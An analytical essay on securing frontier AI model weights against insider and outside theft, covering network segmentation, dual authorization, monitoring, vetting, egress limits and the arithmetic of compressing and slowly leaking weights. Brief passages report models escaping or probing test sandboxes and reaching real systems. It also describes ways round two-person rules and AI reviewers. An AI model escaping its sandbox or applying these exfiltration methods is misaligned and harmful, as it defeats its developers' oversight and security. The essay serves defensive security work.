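| Segmentation | Separates environments of different sensitivity | Between zones |
| Approved programs only | Blocks all other software on employees' devices | Laptops |
| Hardware security keys | Defeat fake login pages | Login |
| Approved devices only | Keep other devices out of systems that contain weights | Login |
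| Hourly re-authentication | Limits how long a stolen privileged session is useful | Cloud administration |
| Source restrictions | Refuse sensitive operations from unapproved locations | Storage and cloud administration |
| Central monitoring | Collects logs and flags unusual patterns | Throughout |

Five of the ten controls are mainly meant to stop an outsider from passing as an employee: the rules on programs, the rules on devices, the hardware keys, the hourly login and the source restrictions. An employee using a company laptop routinely satisfies all five. The controls that most directly affect that employee are the second approver, the storage restrictions, the egress limits and the monitoring.

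The public also can't tell how completely Anthropic applies these controls. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company redacted caveats on six of the ten and didn't identify which six. In February it had marked a redaction on only one, the second approver. Anthropic may have found more exceptions since then, or it may have written about them more frankly in the unredacted version.

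The ten are a selection. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had added more than 100 controls to reach ASL-3 and was still working to resolve "exceptions and bypasses". For code repositories that contain security infrastructure or weights, it required signed changes, extra reviews in some cases and a named team responsible for critical parts. Its model Claude helps review routine changes. The required signatures are weaker than those in the SL5 draft because they show who changed the source code, whereas an enclave's accelerator would check a signature before running anything.

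The rule about approved programs differs in a similar way. Anthropic's list applies it to employees' devices, where it blocks malware, while Thiergart and colleagues apply it to the machines that hold the weights, where it would also restrict researchers. Anthropic may well have further limits on its clusters, but they are not among the ten.

Practice and the draft differ most on location. Anthropic serves its main models through three companies' clouds, and in February 2026 it was also running a government version in Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret work. It requires outside hosts to have controls equivalent to its own, including code review by more than one person, logical separation, audit logs, protection against insiders and approval before anyone gains access to a deployed model. It relies on the hosts to carry these out.

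Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes a more ambitious design for hosted models, based on confidential computing, which is hardware protection that hides data in use from the machine's operator. The design has three main components: the inference service, a procedure for delivering the model to it, and an environment for building the software that runs inside the protected area. These correspond roughly to the inference zone, the loading step and the code-signing process. The white paper sets out design principles and doesn't show that Anthropic already runs Claude this way.

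Anthropic has cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, which may be the most relevant change of 2026. A thief now has fewer accounts to hijack. The cut does less to shrink the group of "sophisticated" insiders whom ASL-3 excludes, because Anthropic also counts people who can request temporary access.

OpenAI's recent publications on isolation deal with a different kind of escape, that of a model getting out of its test environment. In *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026), the company announced offline environments for training and evaluating frontier models, with several layers of isolation around them. It then had its strongest models attack the boundaries and grouped their findings into three categories: escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication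 between tasks that were meant to be isolated. A month later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* placed these sandboxes first in a series of safeguards that continues with alignment tests and close monitoring once staff start to use a model.

After a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI concluded that isolation alone couldn't contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. This matters for theft by people too, because developers use virtual machines and network rules to confine employees' programs as well as AI agents, and an employee could set a capable model to look for the same kinds of flaw in those controls.

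Google has published less about weights. BeyondCorp covers employees' access to company applications, and the RAND levels in Google DeepMind's safety framework indicate how much protection Google is aiming for. Neither explains how the store, the keys and the network fit together. Google does have one advantage, which is that it can run its models on its own chips in its own data centres, so it doesn't have to trust another company's staff with the models.

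### Four people at the boundaries

How much the design restricts someone depends on their job. Take four people at an imaginary developer that has built all of it.

A support contractor answers customers' complaints on a laptop that can reach the ticket system and a page of account details. To reproduce a fault, the contractor sends the model prompts through the public gateway. If the contractor tries to connect to the weight store, the first boundary blocks the connection because neither the account nor the device is on the approved list. Segmentation works very well here. It would work less well if the contractor staffed the internal help desk and could reset employees' logins, because someone who can give out an engineer's credentials has a small part of the control plane.

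The researcher can reach the weights through the public gateway or the job interface. Network rules block neither, because the developer built both for the researcher to use. The obstacles are the review of submitted code and any limits the interface puts on results. A dishonest researcher would need to get code past the colleague or program that checks it, and busy reviewers miss things. At a company that still allows direct access to the weights, the researcher could instead request an hour of it, and would then need to persuade the second approver.

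The storage administrator can copy every file in the store, and perhaps delete them all, but can't decrypt any of them, because the key service has no need to give this person's account access to the keys. This protection depends on how the company set up its encryption. Many cloud storage services decrypt files automatically for any account with permission to read them, so an administrator who can grant themselves read access gets usable weights despite the encryption. Fake weights can add some protection. Anthropic planned in 2024 to plant some that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, so that any attempt to open them would raise an alarm with few false positives. However, an administrator who helped to set up the store might know which files are fake.

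The control-plane administrator can change the boundaries that stop the other three. This person decides which accounts may read the store, which machines the key service trusts and where the inference zone may send traffic. Enforcement points apply whatever rules they receive, so a dishonest administrator does not need to bypass them.

### Guarding the control plane

The usual remedy is to stop administrators from changing the live system directly. Instead, they write each change as code, a second person reviews it, and an automated process applies it. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to require this for all new production infrastructure, with the security team reviewing the changes. A dishonest administrator would then have to get a harmful change past a reviewer, much as the researcher would.

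Software can do part of the reviewing. Anthropic has a Claude model read proposed changes and look for mismatches between their stated purpose and actual effect. It also runs what it calls invariant tests on some infrastructure code. For example, if two machines should never be able to exchange traffic, a test checks that they can't, and a change that opens a route between them fails. Anthropic expects this to expose mistakes and malice. It is a good defence against an administrator secretly changing the rules, as long as the administrator can't also edit the test.

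Configuration mistakes are common enough to matter. When Anthropic searched the records of its recent internal evaluations in August 2026, it found various misconfigured sandboxes that its models had made use of, though none of these cases compromised a system outside the sandbox. In three earlier incidents, models had reached real systems because someone had left internet access open in an outside evaluator's environment. These were test environments with no weights at stake, but the people who configure a weight store use much the same tools, and a planned boundary may be missing from the running system.

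Some changes can also bypass review. Companies usually keep an emergency account that can alter the live system immediately, because a fault may need fixing before a second reviewer is available. Anyone who can use that account can skip review, so its use should alert people the administrator doesn't control. A developer can limit the damage further by giving the keys, the network and the logs to three separate groups of administrators. In a rented data centre, the cloud company has its own control plane underneath the developer's, and the developer's reviewers don't see changes made there.

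Thiergart and colleagues go further by moving some of the rules out of the control plane. Hardware enforces the egress limit, and the accelerator blocks the host from reading its protected memory even when the host's administrator has full privileges. The SL5 Network has no link to the internet, so no software setting can connect it. An administrator would have to alter equipment in a guarded room to undo these boundaries, and the draft requires two authorised people to be present there at all times.

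Some of the administrator's power would then pass to other people. Whoever signs code for the enclave decides which programs can run alongside the weights, and the chip's manufacturer signs the firmware that enforces the memory rules. A developer that adopted the design would have to guard its signing keys as carefully as the keys that decrypt the weights.

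## What does segmentation stop when the thief is on the staff?

Zero trust confines each account to what its owner's job requires. Rose and colleagues write that a properly built system should keep a compromised account from reaching anything outside its "normal purview or access patterns". They apply the same reasoning to dishonest employees and outsiders with stolen passwords, because both use valid accounts. So segmentation protects the weights well from staff who don't need them for their work, but does little to stop staff who do.

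Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees, of whom 100 need access to the weights, and each employee independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance in any year of being willing to steal them. (The rate is invented for illustration.) If all 3,000 could reach the weights, there would be about a 95% chance each year that at least one person with access was willing to steal them. If segmentation limits access to the 100 who need it, the chance falls to about 9.5%.

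The real benefit is probably smaller because attackers adapt. Rose and colleagues expect them to concentrate on the accounts that have access to what they want, which would raise the risk for each of the 100. An attacker who got into the tool that stores the access rules could look up who those people are. Rose and colleagues base their argument on how the design works and give no figures for how much zero trust reduces losses to insiders.

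### Narrowing the job

A developer can also limit what the 100 can do, for example by making their access temporary. At SL3, RAND recommends that nobody have persistent access. An engineer requests permission for a particular task, and the permission expires after a few hours.

Suppose each of the 100 needs access for four hours a month. With standing permissions, every account can reach the weights for all 730 hours of an average month, compared with about 0.5% of that time with temporary permissions. An outsider who hijacks an account will then usually have to request access, which someone may question, but an employee can wait for a genuine task that requires it. Four hours is also more than enough for a theft, since two terabytes take about 27 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection unless an egress limit slows the transfer.

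RAND also proposes preventing even authorised users from reading the weights directly. Staff would instead call functions that the security team had certified as hard to abuse. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests two such functions. The first runs data through the model and returns the results from its final layer. The researcher works out how those results should change and sends the corrections back through the second. The researcher can then train on top of the model without opening the weights file.

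Certifying these functions is difficult. A program can collect all the weights by repeatedly calling a function that returns only one. RAND gives a subtler example, a function that can leak the weights because it lets an engineer choose any formula for scoring the model's errors. Reviewers therefore have to consider what someone could learn from millions of calls. Many existing tools, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, need full access and could not be certified. For that work, RAND suggests either a server that runs any code but restricts its output or an isolated room that nobody can carry data out of.

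A study by Sella Nevo's team at RAND proposes caps on the number of people with each kind of access. Up to 100 may run their own code with restricted output, 50 may use the isolated network and 20 may make copies of the weights. Several people, including a senior executive, must also approve each full copy. Nevo said in an interview that actual numbers were higher in 2024, with hundreds of people having access even at the companies that took security most seriously (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*).

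The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about these caps. Some insisted the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. The dispute matters less with good interfaces, because a researcher who can only call certified functions adds much less risk than one who can read the file.

They also give more power to whoever writes the interface. RAND therefore requires at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, and wants a security review before a sensitive action takes effect, even if this causes a significant delay. A cryptographic signature can confirm that the machine is running the approved version, but it will still be valid if that version contains a hidden function the reviewers missed. RAND also warns that people could bypass the review by using a "force submit" option, editing the files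 directly, or exploiting an unfixed flaw in the review software.

Reviewers may also have too much to read. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on covert tampering with models, cites the creator of the coding tool Claude Code, who said AI had written all of his code contributions in December 2025. If engineers produce more code with AI, the company has to find more reviewers, let them spend less time on each change, or give part of the reviewing to AI.

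### Two people instead of one

Under dual authorization, the system carries out an action only after a second authorised person approves it. For example, an engineer who wants to copy a model to a new data centre submits a request that names the model, the destination and the reason. The storage service releases the files only after a colleague logs in separately and approves the request. Thiergart and colleagues emphasise operations that involve the protected models or their encryption keys. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

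In the example above, the chance that at least one of the 100 authorised people is willing to take part in a theft is about 9.5% a year. The chance that nobody is willing is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, and the chance that exactly one person is willing is 100 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹⁹, or about 9.06%. That leaves about 0.46% for two or more. If a theft takes two people instead of one, the chance that enough people are willing therefore falls from about 1 in 10 a year to about 1 in 200.

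Shrinking the group helps even more once the rule is in place. With 20 authorised people instead of 100, the chance that at least one is willing falls by a factor of about five, to about 2%, and the chance that at least two are willing falls by a factor of about 25, to about 0.02%. The second chance falls faster because it depends on the number of possible pairs, which drops from 4,950 to 190.

These results depend heavily on the assumed rate, and Nevo's own illustration is much gloomier. He doubts that any chief executive has 50 employees each of whom they could trust with 98% confidence not to steal the weights. Even with 50 such people, he points out, there is almost a two-thirds chance that at least one would steal them. If a theft required two people, the chance would fall to about 26%, still far too high for a company that regards theft of its model as a catastrophe.

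The calculation also assumes that one person's willingness is independent of another's, which is false when the same party recruits both. Suppose all the risk comes from one intelligence service, which has a 1% chance of targeting the company in a given year. If it does, each authorised person has a 10% chance of giving in. The average risk per person is still 1 in 1,000 (1% × 10%), but the outcome is very different.

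| Yearly chance, for illustration | 100 authorised people | 20 authorised people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent: at least one willing | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| Independent: at least two willing | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| One recruiter: at least one willing | 1.0% | 0.88% |
| One recruiter: at least two willing | 1.0% | 0.61% |

With 100 people, the second approver now makes almost no difference, because in a year when the service attacks, it nearly always finds two people who will help. With 20 people, the rule still helps a little, but the two-person risk is about 30 times higher than the calculation that assumed independence gave.

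A recruiter can win over two colleagues even if neither wants to betray the company. RAND notes that recruiters can hide who they are and choose a story to suit each person's beliefs. Nevo gives the example of an employee who wants AI companies to be more open and thinks they are helping a journalist. Colleagues often share such beliefs, so a story that works on one may well work on another. A recruiter can also start by asking for small favours that break minor rules, then threaten to report the violations if the employee refuses to go further.

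But a recruiter risks being reported with each approach to an employee. If each employee has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that ten approaches all go unreported is only about 35%. RAND therefore recommends training staff to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. It cites a US Defense Department report, which found that in almost 40% of cases where a court convicted an employee of taking data out, other people had noticed something worrying before the arrest.

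An engineer who can pick their own approver needs only one accomplice among 99 colleagues. If the system picks at random, it will choose that accomplice about 1% of the time, and repeated requests leave a record. The NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues adopt suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. Rotation works best within a small group, because every extra approver is another person a thief could recruit.

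### Careless approvers, emergencies and administrators

A thief may not need an accomplice if the approver isn't paying attention. Suppose approvers carelessly grant 5% of dishonest requests. In the example with 100 people, the yearly chance that a willing thief exists and gets a single request approved is about 0.48% (9.5% × 5%). Carelessness at that rate adds about as much risk as the chance that two people are independently willing to steal. A thief who made five requests would have about a 23% chance of getting at least one approved, although each refusal might lead someone to investigate.

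A dishonest request can deceive even an attentive approver, because developers do copy weights to new data centres and an honest request can have the same wording. The approver needs a way to check the stated reason, such as a record of the planned move that the requester can't edit. It also helps if the approval covers one exact action. Someone who approves "maintenance access for four hours" may unintentionally make it possible to copy the weights.

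Software approvers have their own weaknesses. Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that an attacker might trick a software agent into granting access or doing something the attacker has no permission to do. They added that such agents may face weaker login checks than people. These concerns are more practical now that Anthropic uses Claude to help review changes. A dishonest employee can't bribe an AI reviewer or count on it getting bored, but may be able to test wording on a similar model until something gets through.

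Emergencies also make the two-person rule harder to keep. NIST advises organisations to consider the danger of requiring two people when public safety depends on an immediate response. At an AI company the usual emergency is an outage, and a thief could claim or cause one to gain access to an emergency account that skips review. RAND accepts longer outages at SL5, where staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault in the running service. A company that can't tolerate longer outages could keep a second approver on call at all hours, which costs money but doesn't weaken the rule.

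Administrators of the policy engine are a harder problem, because they can rewrite its rules. Rose and colleagues recommend logging and auditing every change, but an audit may reveal the theft only after it has happened. Someone who controls both the rules and the accounts could also get round dual authorization by creating a second account and using it to approve their own request, so that the log shows two names for one person's actions.

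Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing dual authorization with cryptography, an approach they call split knowledge. In a simple version, the system generates a random number as long as the decryption key, combines the two mathematically and destroys the original key. One custodian holds the random number and another holds the combined result. Neither piece alone reveals anything about the key, but the two together recover it. An administrator who changes the approval rules still can't decrypt the weights, because the missing piece isn't in the system. Other versions create several pieces and require only some of them, such as any three of five, so the company can still recover the key when a custodian is ill.

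However, the full key has to exist on some machine while the system uses it, and an administrator who controls that machine might be able to copy it. For a service that runs all day, the developer has to load the key and leave it there. Split knowledge therefore works better for stored weights, backups and occasional transfers than for a model that is answering customers.

Separation of duties deals with the same problem by giving different steps to different people. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* describes it as dividing tasks so that no single person or team can carry out an operation that broadly affects the whole system. It is less burdensome than dual authorization because separate teams can run the accounts, keys and logs without seeking a second approval for each routine task.

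This separation between teams can also weaken without anyone intending it. An engineer who moves from the storage team to the key team may keep the old permissions, and a small company may not have enough specialists to staff both teams. A manager in charge of all three teams can order each to do its part of a theft, and each team might see only its own part. A company can catch leftover permissions by reviewing them regularly. To guard against such a manager, it needs a rule that lets each team refuse an order and report it outside the chain of command.

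### Watching for unusual behaviour

Rose and colleagues expect zero trust to help with detection as well as access. The trust algorithm can compare a request with the person's past behaviour and refuse it if it looks unusual. For example, it might refuse an engineer who usually works on one model and suddenly asks for six. RAND's SL3 measures add automatic alerts for large increases in traffic, very long connections and similar changes, and have people inspect a sample of the activity. RAND would also tell employees about the monitoring, in the hope of deterring some of them.

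Monitoring that compares people's activity with their past behaviour works best against someone who does something new. An engineer whose job includes copying weights between data centres has a history full of large transfers, and one more may not stand out. A patient thief could also change habits slowly enough that the system treats the new pattern as normal.

Published error rates for this kind of detection come mostly from small or artificial tests. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) gave two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, a set of 381 ordinary logs and four that showed an insider threat. Both models caught all four, but GPT-4o raised considerably more false alarms than Claude. Its false alarm rate was slightly above 10%, which would be about 38 false alarms. Four cases are too few to show that either model would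 catch nearly every thief.

*OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic company data, shows that models with the same F1 score can have very different false-positive rates. F1 combines how many threats a model catches with how often its flags are correct, and DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both scored 0.80. DeepSeek had a false-positive rate of 2.1% and escalated three people, while Llama had a rate of 81.3% and escalated 41. A security team could investigate three people properly, but a system that flags nearly everyone gives the team almost no information about whom to investigate.

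The evidence from real use is about AI agents. *ADR* (2026) describes a company's system for detecting dangerous behaviour in its AI agents' sessions. Of the alerts that reached human reviewers, 34% were real problems and 49% were false alarms. The other 17% were correct detections of harmless activity, mostly by the company's own security testers. Complex but legitimate work, such as analysing large collections of code, caused many of the false alarms. AI researchers do plenty of work like this, so monitoring them may well produce many false alarms too.

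The language models in the two insider tests are old, and current ones may do better. But even a good detector has trouble with rare crimes, as the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson described for intrusion detection in 2000. If DeepSeek's 2.1% were a yearly rate, the system would flag about two innocent people a year among the 100 authorised. On average, only 0.1 of those 100 people a year is willing to steal, so even if the system caught every thief, only about 1 in 22 of the people it flagged would be guilty.

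Two investigations a year are manageable. Applied to all 3,000 employees, the same system would flag about 63 innocent people a year, and investigating them would take far more work and could sour relations with the staff. Cutting the number of people with access also makes it practical to closely watch those who still have it.

Analysts who get too many false alarms often add exceptions to the detection rules. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist. Each one may be sensible when an analyst adds it, but together they describe behaviour that the system will ignore, and a security employee who can read the rules can see what that behaviour is.

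A company that plants decoys, such as the fake weights Anthropic planned to plant, still has to decide how much evidence it needs before accusing someone who might have opened one by mistake. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models this choice mathematically. In the model, demanding more evidence reduces false accusations if everything else stays the same, but this advantage can disappear once the company changes the number of decoys and the length of monitoring to catch the same share of malicious insiders. The best threshold depends on how much harm a missed thief does compared with a false accusation. For frontier weights, a missed thief probably does far more harm, which favours acting on thin evidence, at least by suspending access while someone asks questions.

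RAND includes decoys at SL3 but notes that many experts believe they are ineffective. Decoys are weakest against employees who already use the real weights and so have little reason to open a fake copy.

Monitoring also has to be fast. If an unrestricted copy takes 27 minutes, an alert that an analyst reads the next morning can help identify the thief but can't recover the file. At SL4, RAND adds hardware protection for the logs and a compulsory delay for review. Banerjee and Aarne say that tamper-proof logging and insider-threat programmes remain significantly underdeveloped. They are mainly concerned with people who alter models, but a theft investigation would rely on the same logs.

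### Vetting the people who remain

Some people will need powerful access whatever the developer does, so the last defence is to choose them carefully. Thiergart and colleagues assign every job to one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. The checks and obligations get stricter at each level.

| Level | Background check | Main obligations |
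| --- | --- | --- |
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Detailed disclosure form | Confidentiality agreement; acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Detailed disclosure form | Also report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form, plus interviews with the person and their references | Also give notice of travel; acknowledge dual authorization |
| SenL-5 | Form, plus interviews with the person and their references | Also follow special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

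Monitoring also increases, from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits at the lowest level to close monitoring of custodians' work on the most sensitive systems. The company repeats the background check every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. That is surprisingly infrequent for a standard meant to protect against the most capable states. RAND asks for extensive screening every six months at SL3, two levels lower, for anyone with access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues may be relying on continuous monitoring between checks, since a warning sign also triggers a new one.

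Only SenL-5 staff may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and even they may not be there alone. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and suppliers' technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort who stays with them throughout. A second person in the room is a stronger safeguard than one who approves requests on a screen, because they can see what the first person is doing. The escort still needs enough technical knowledge to tell a repair from an attack.

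Personnel records can help a company decide which employees to watch more closely. NIST guidance cites strong evidence that some insider crimes follow visible trouble at work, such as lasting resentment or conflicts with colleagues. It also warns that using these records could raise serious privacy concerns, and advises involving lawyers. Employees who think that complaining will mark them as suspects may stop complaining, and the company would then lose both the warning signs and the reports it needs from colleagues.

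Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough for SL5. Their disclosure form is modeled on the US government's security clearance form, but a company can check the answers only against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. They call the scheme the strongest approximation of government clearance that is feasible for a private company, and list whether it is sufficient as an open question. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers.

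They present dual authorization partly as a way to make up for this weakness. It only partly does so, because both approvers have passed the same checks, and a state that has trained one agent to pass them could train two. RAND adds that many companies select candidates by similar criteria, so a state can prepare agents before deciding which company to target.

Better background checks would do little about extortion, because an honest employee with a clean record can be forced to steal years after being hired. Nevo notes that some governments jail or torture the relatives of people who refuse to cooperate, and thinks most employees would give in. Frequent screening might pick up signs of distress, but the company is more likely to learn of a threat if employees believe that reporting it will get them help and won't get them fired.

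Later work at RAND supports treating recruitment as an ordinary danger. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts about theft of the techniques behind AI models. The experts rated attacks through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest. The rating doesn't directly apply to weights, because an employee can explain a technique in conversation but can't memorise two terabytes of numbers. Someone stealing weights has to move a very large file out of the building or across the network, so technical controls might still stop the theft after every check on the person has failed.

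## Can a limit on outgoing data keep the weights in?

An egress limit relies on a model's weights being much larger than its answers. A page of text takes up about 3 kilobytes, so two terabytes of weights equal roughly 670 million pages. If a developer lets out only as much data each day as its users need, a thief has to take the weights out slowly, which gives the developer time to notice. The limit applies equally to an engineer with every permission and an outsider with a stolen password, so it could hinder even the insiders whom other network controls let through.

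*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) made an early and detailed case for limiting outgoing data. Greenblatt argued that a company's best model is unlikely to generate vastly more text than it was trained on, because a company expecting that much use would do better to spend more on training. Under the standard recipe of the time, a model was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so its total output should be roughly comparable in size to its weights. In Greenblatt's example, a future model writes a short book for each of 8 billion people. With very optimistic compression, the books would take up 10 terabytes and the model 100.

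Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance that an upload limit could cheaply force attackers to break into the building, and a 60% chance that it would at least be a useful line of defence.

### Software limits and hardware limits

Anthropic described its egress controls as "preliminary" when it introduced them in May 2025. Its security systems can block traffic if they detect a possible theft from unusual bandwidth use. Anthropic expected to lower the limits enough to make it very difficult for a thief to get the weights out before being detected. It also said the work had forced it to find out what data were leaving its systems and why, which helped its other monitoring.

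A control like this works only if the monitoring recognises the theft and no administrator has changed the rule.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce a fixed limit on the data leaving the weight enclave, whatever the software on either side requests. A limit of 10 gigabytes a day is a little under one megabit per second, slower than most home broadband. Their draft also includes monitoring, traffic analysis and regular tests in which the organisation tries to get data out, but the hardware limit should hold even if all of these fail.

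A limit on outgoing data relies on the assumption that the protected model is much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. If the model isn't much larger, Thiergart and colleagues say, the developer needs other controls. They haven't yet proposed a figure for the limit and list it as an open question.

The developer also has to add up the limits at all its sites. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which 10,000 servers each leak a different ten-thousandth of the weights. On a more ordinary scale, 20 data centres that are each limited to 10 gigabytes a day can together let out 200 gigabytes a day, enough to lose a one-terabyte model in five days. An outside intruder might struggle to get into all 20, but an infrastructure engineer may already have access to them.

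### How low can the limit go?

A developer that sells access to its model can't set the limit below what its customers need. Rinberg (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, estimated that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about a terabyte in size. On those figures, if the limit were the only defence, a thief could send out the whole model in about a day. Both figures are rough guesses, but a commenter on the post, using other data, got a similar ratio, with 1 to 10 terabytes of output per data centre per day and a model of 1 to 10 terabytes.

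One day is the worst case because it assumes the thief uses the whole allowance, which would displace every customer's answers. Another commenter suggested that someone would notice if all requests failed for 24 hours. In practice, a thief would get only part of the allowance. However, the developer has to leave room for busy periods, and at quiet times a thief could use that spare capacity without displacing anyone.

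The developer can lower the limit by compressing the answers. Compression software uses fewer bits for text that it can predict, and language models predict text very well. In Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, a small model reduced chatbot answers to 18% of their size, or 9% with extra training on the topic of the conversation. In Rinberg's example, this extends the time needed to steal the weights from one day to five days, or ten with the extra training. Asking the model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compressing it roughly doubles the time again, to 20 days.

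Rinberg and colleagues also tested a more extreme method, in which a weak model outside the boundary drafts an answer and a strong model inside answers ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits have to leave. Among problems that the weak model had got wrong and the strong model could solve, this corrected 23% to 72% of the answers on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. If the method worked every time, Rinberg's figure of one day would rise to 250 days.

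Those results probably overstate how much ten bits can convey. The strong model could see the correct solution when it answered the questions. The weak model did nearly as well on several tests when it answered its own questions. On a set of school arithmetic problems, it corrected 19% of its mistakes alone and 23% with the strong model's help, and on competition mathematics it did better alone. Much of the gain seems to come from making the weak model check its work. Rinberg says the method isn't ready for production.

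The limit also protects large models better than small ones. Greenblatt later added a note that the approach looked somewhat less compelling because companies, particularly OpenAI, had begun to release smaller models. Customised models raise the same problem, because a developer can adapt a model by training a small add-on file, often around 100 megabytes, and leaving the original weights unchanged. Rinberg estimates that a thief could send out such a file in 2.4 hours under a limit of one gigabyte a day.

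### The arithmetic of a slow theft

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, give a simple formula for how long a theft takes:

T = (M × c) ÷ L

T is the number of days, M is the size of the weights, and L is the amount of stolen data that can leave each day without setting off an alarm. L is calculated from the number of customer accounts the thief controls, the amount of data each account receives, and the share of that data that could carry hidden data.

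The term c is the fraction of the weights' original size that remains after compression, so 16-fold compression means c = 1/16. Brown and colleagues call c the "multiplicative reduction" in size, which could be misread as 16, but their own estimates use a fraction, 1/32. Multiplying by 16 would imply that compression makes a model take longer to steal.

If the defenders have a fixed chance p of detecting the theft each day, a thief who needs T days has a (1 − p)^T chance of finishing. Detection on any day before the last counts as failure because Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole.

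Take a model of one terabyte and an undetected leak of 10 gigabytes a day, with a 2% daily chance of detection.

| | Data to move | Leak per day | Days needed | Chance of finishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No compression | 1 TB | 10 GB | 100 | 13% |
| 16-fold compression | 62.5 GB | 10 GB | 6.25 | 88% |
| 16-fold compression, slower leak | 62.5 GB | 625 MB | 100 | 13% |

To get back to 100 days, the developer has to reduce the leak to 625 megabytes a day. If the thief can always use the same share of the outgoing traffic, the limit has to fall 16-fold. The tenfold reduction that Rinberg and colleagues got from compressing answers without changing their wording would not be enough.

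The last row also assumes that the daily chance of detection stays at 2% when the leak slows down. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores the link between a thief's activity and the risk of detection. If a leak one-sixteenth as large is also one-sixteenth as likely to attract attention on a given day, the thief has an 88% chance of finishing, however long the theft takes. In that case, a lower limit gives the developer more time but doesn't make the alarms more likely to catch the thief. The extra time helps only if the developer uses it to catch the thief in a way that doesn't depend on the size of the leak, such as through a regular audit or a conversation with a worried colleague.

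The kind of output matters even more than compression. Brown and colleagues made rough estimates for a model of 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 terabytes, on a service with 100 million daily users. They assumed a thief could control up to 200,000 of the accounts and use up to a tenth of the data those accounts receive. With these upper limits, the formula gives the following times.

| What an average user receives each day | No compression | 32-fold compression |
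| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The assumption behind the hardware limit doesn't hold for a service that sends out video. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the language model from the servers that assemble the final output, so that only the language model's much smaller output leaves its zone. The other models would still have to send out large files, so a developer couldn't protect those models' weights in the same way.

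### How far can a thief shrink the weights?

Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, but they need the compressed model to work immediately, while a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller the stolen file can be as a result, using two small open models whose weights take up 16 bits each before compression. They tested the repaired models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from school to professional level, where guessing scores about 25%.

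| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | MMLU score | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 | |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 | 1.0 |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 | 1.6 |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 | |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 | 5.0 |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 | 9.3 |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 | 22.0 |

The paper's figure of 16-fold compression comes from the result at 1.15 bits, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. The repair used a billion tokens, compared with 7 trillion in the model's original training. When Brown and colleagues applied the same training to random weights, the model scored no better than guessing, so the repaired model's knowledge must have come from the compressed file.

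The exam score doesn't reflect some of the damage. At 1.15 bits, the repaired model was noticeably worse than the original at predicting ordinary web text. Its average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to choosing among 40 equally likely options, up from 27 for the original.

The larger model lost much more, even with milder compression. But Brown and colleagues repaired it with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what they used for the smaller one, so the experiment can't show whether larger models are harder to compress or this one just needed more training.

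Brown and colleagues think larger models may be easier to compress, and they suggest that reductions of 100-fold or more are possible. Their most extreme example is Llama-3-70B at 0.1 bits per weight, a 160-fold reduction. But they measured only the average difference between the original and compressed weights. Limited resources kept them from running full evaluations of the Llama models, so the paper doesn't show how well a repaired copy would work. A small average error can still include large errors in the most important weights. In the test with a thorough repair, going from 14-fold to 28-fold compression lowered the model's score by another 6.5 points.

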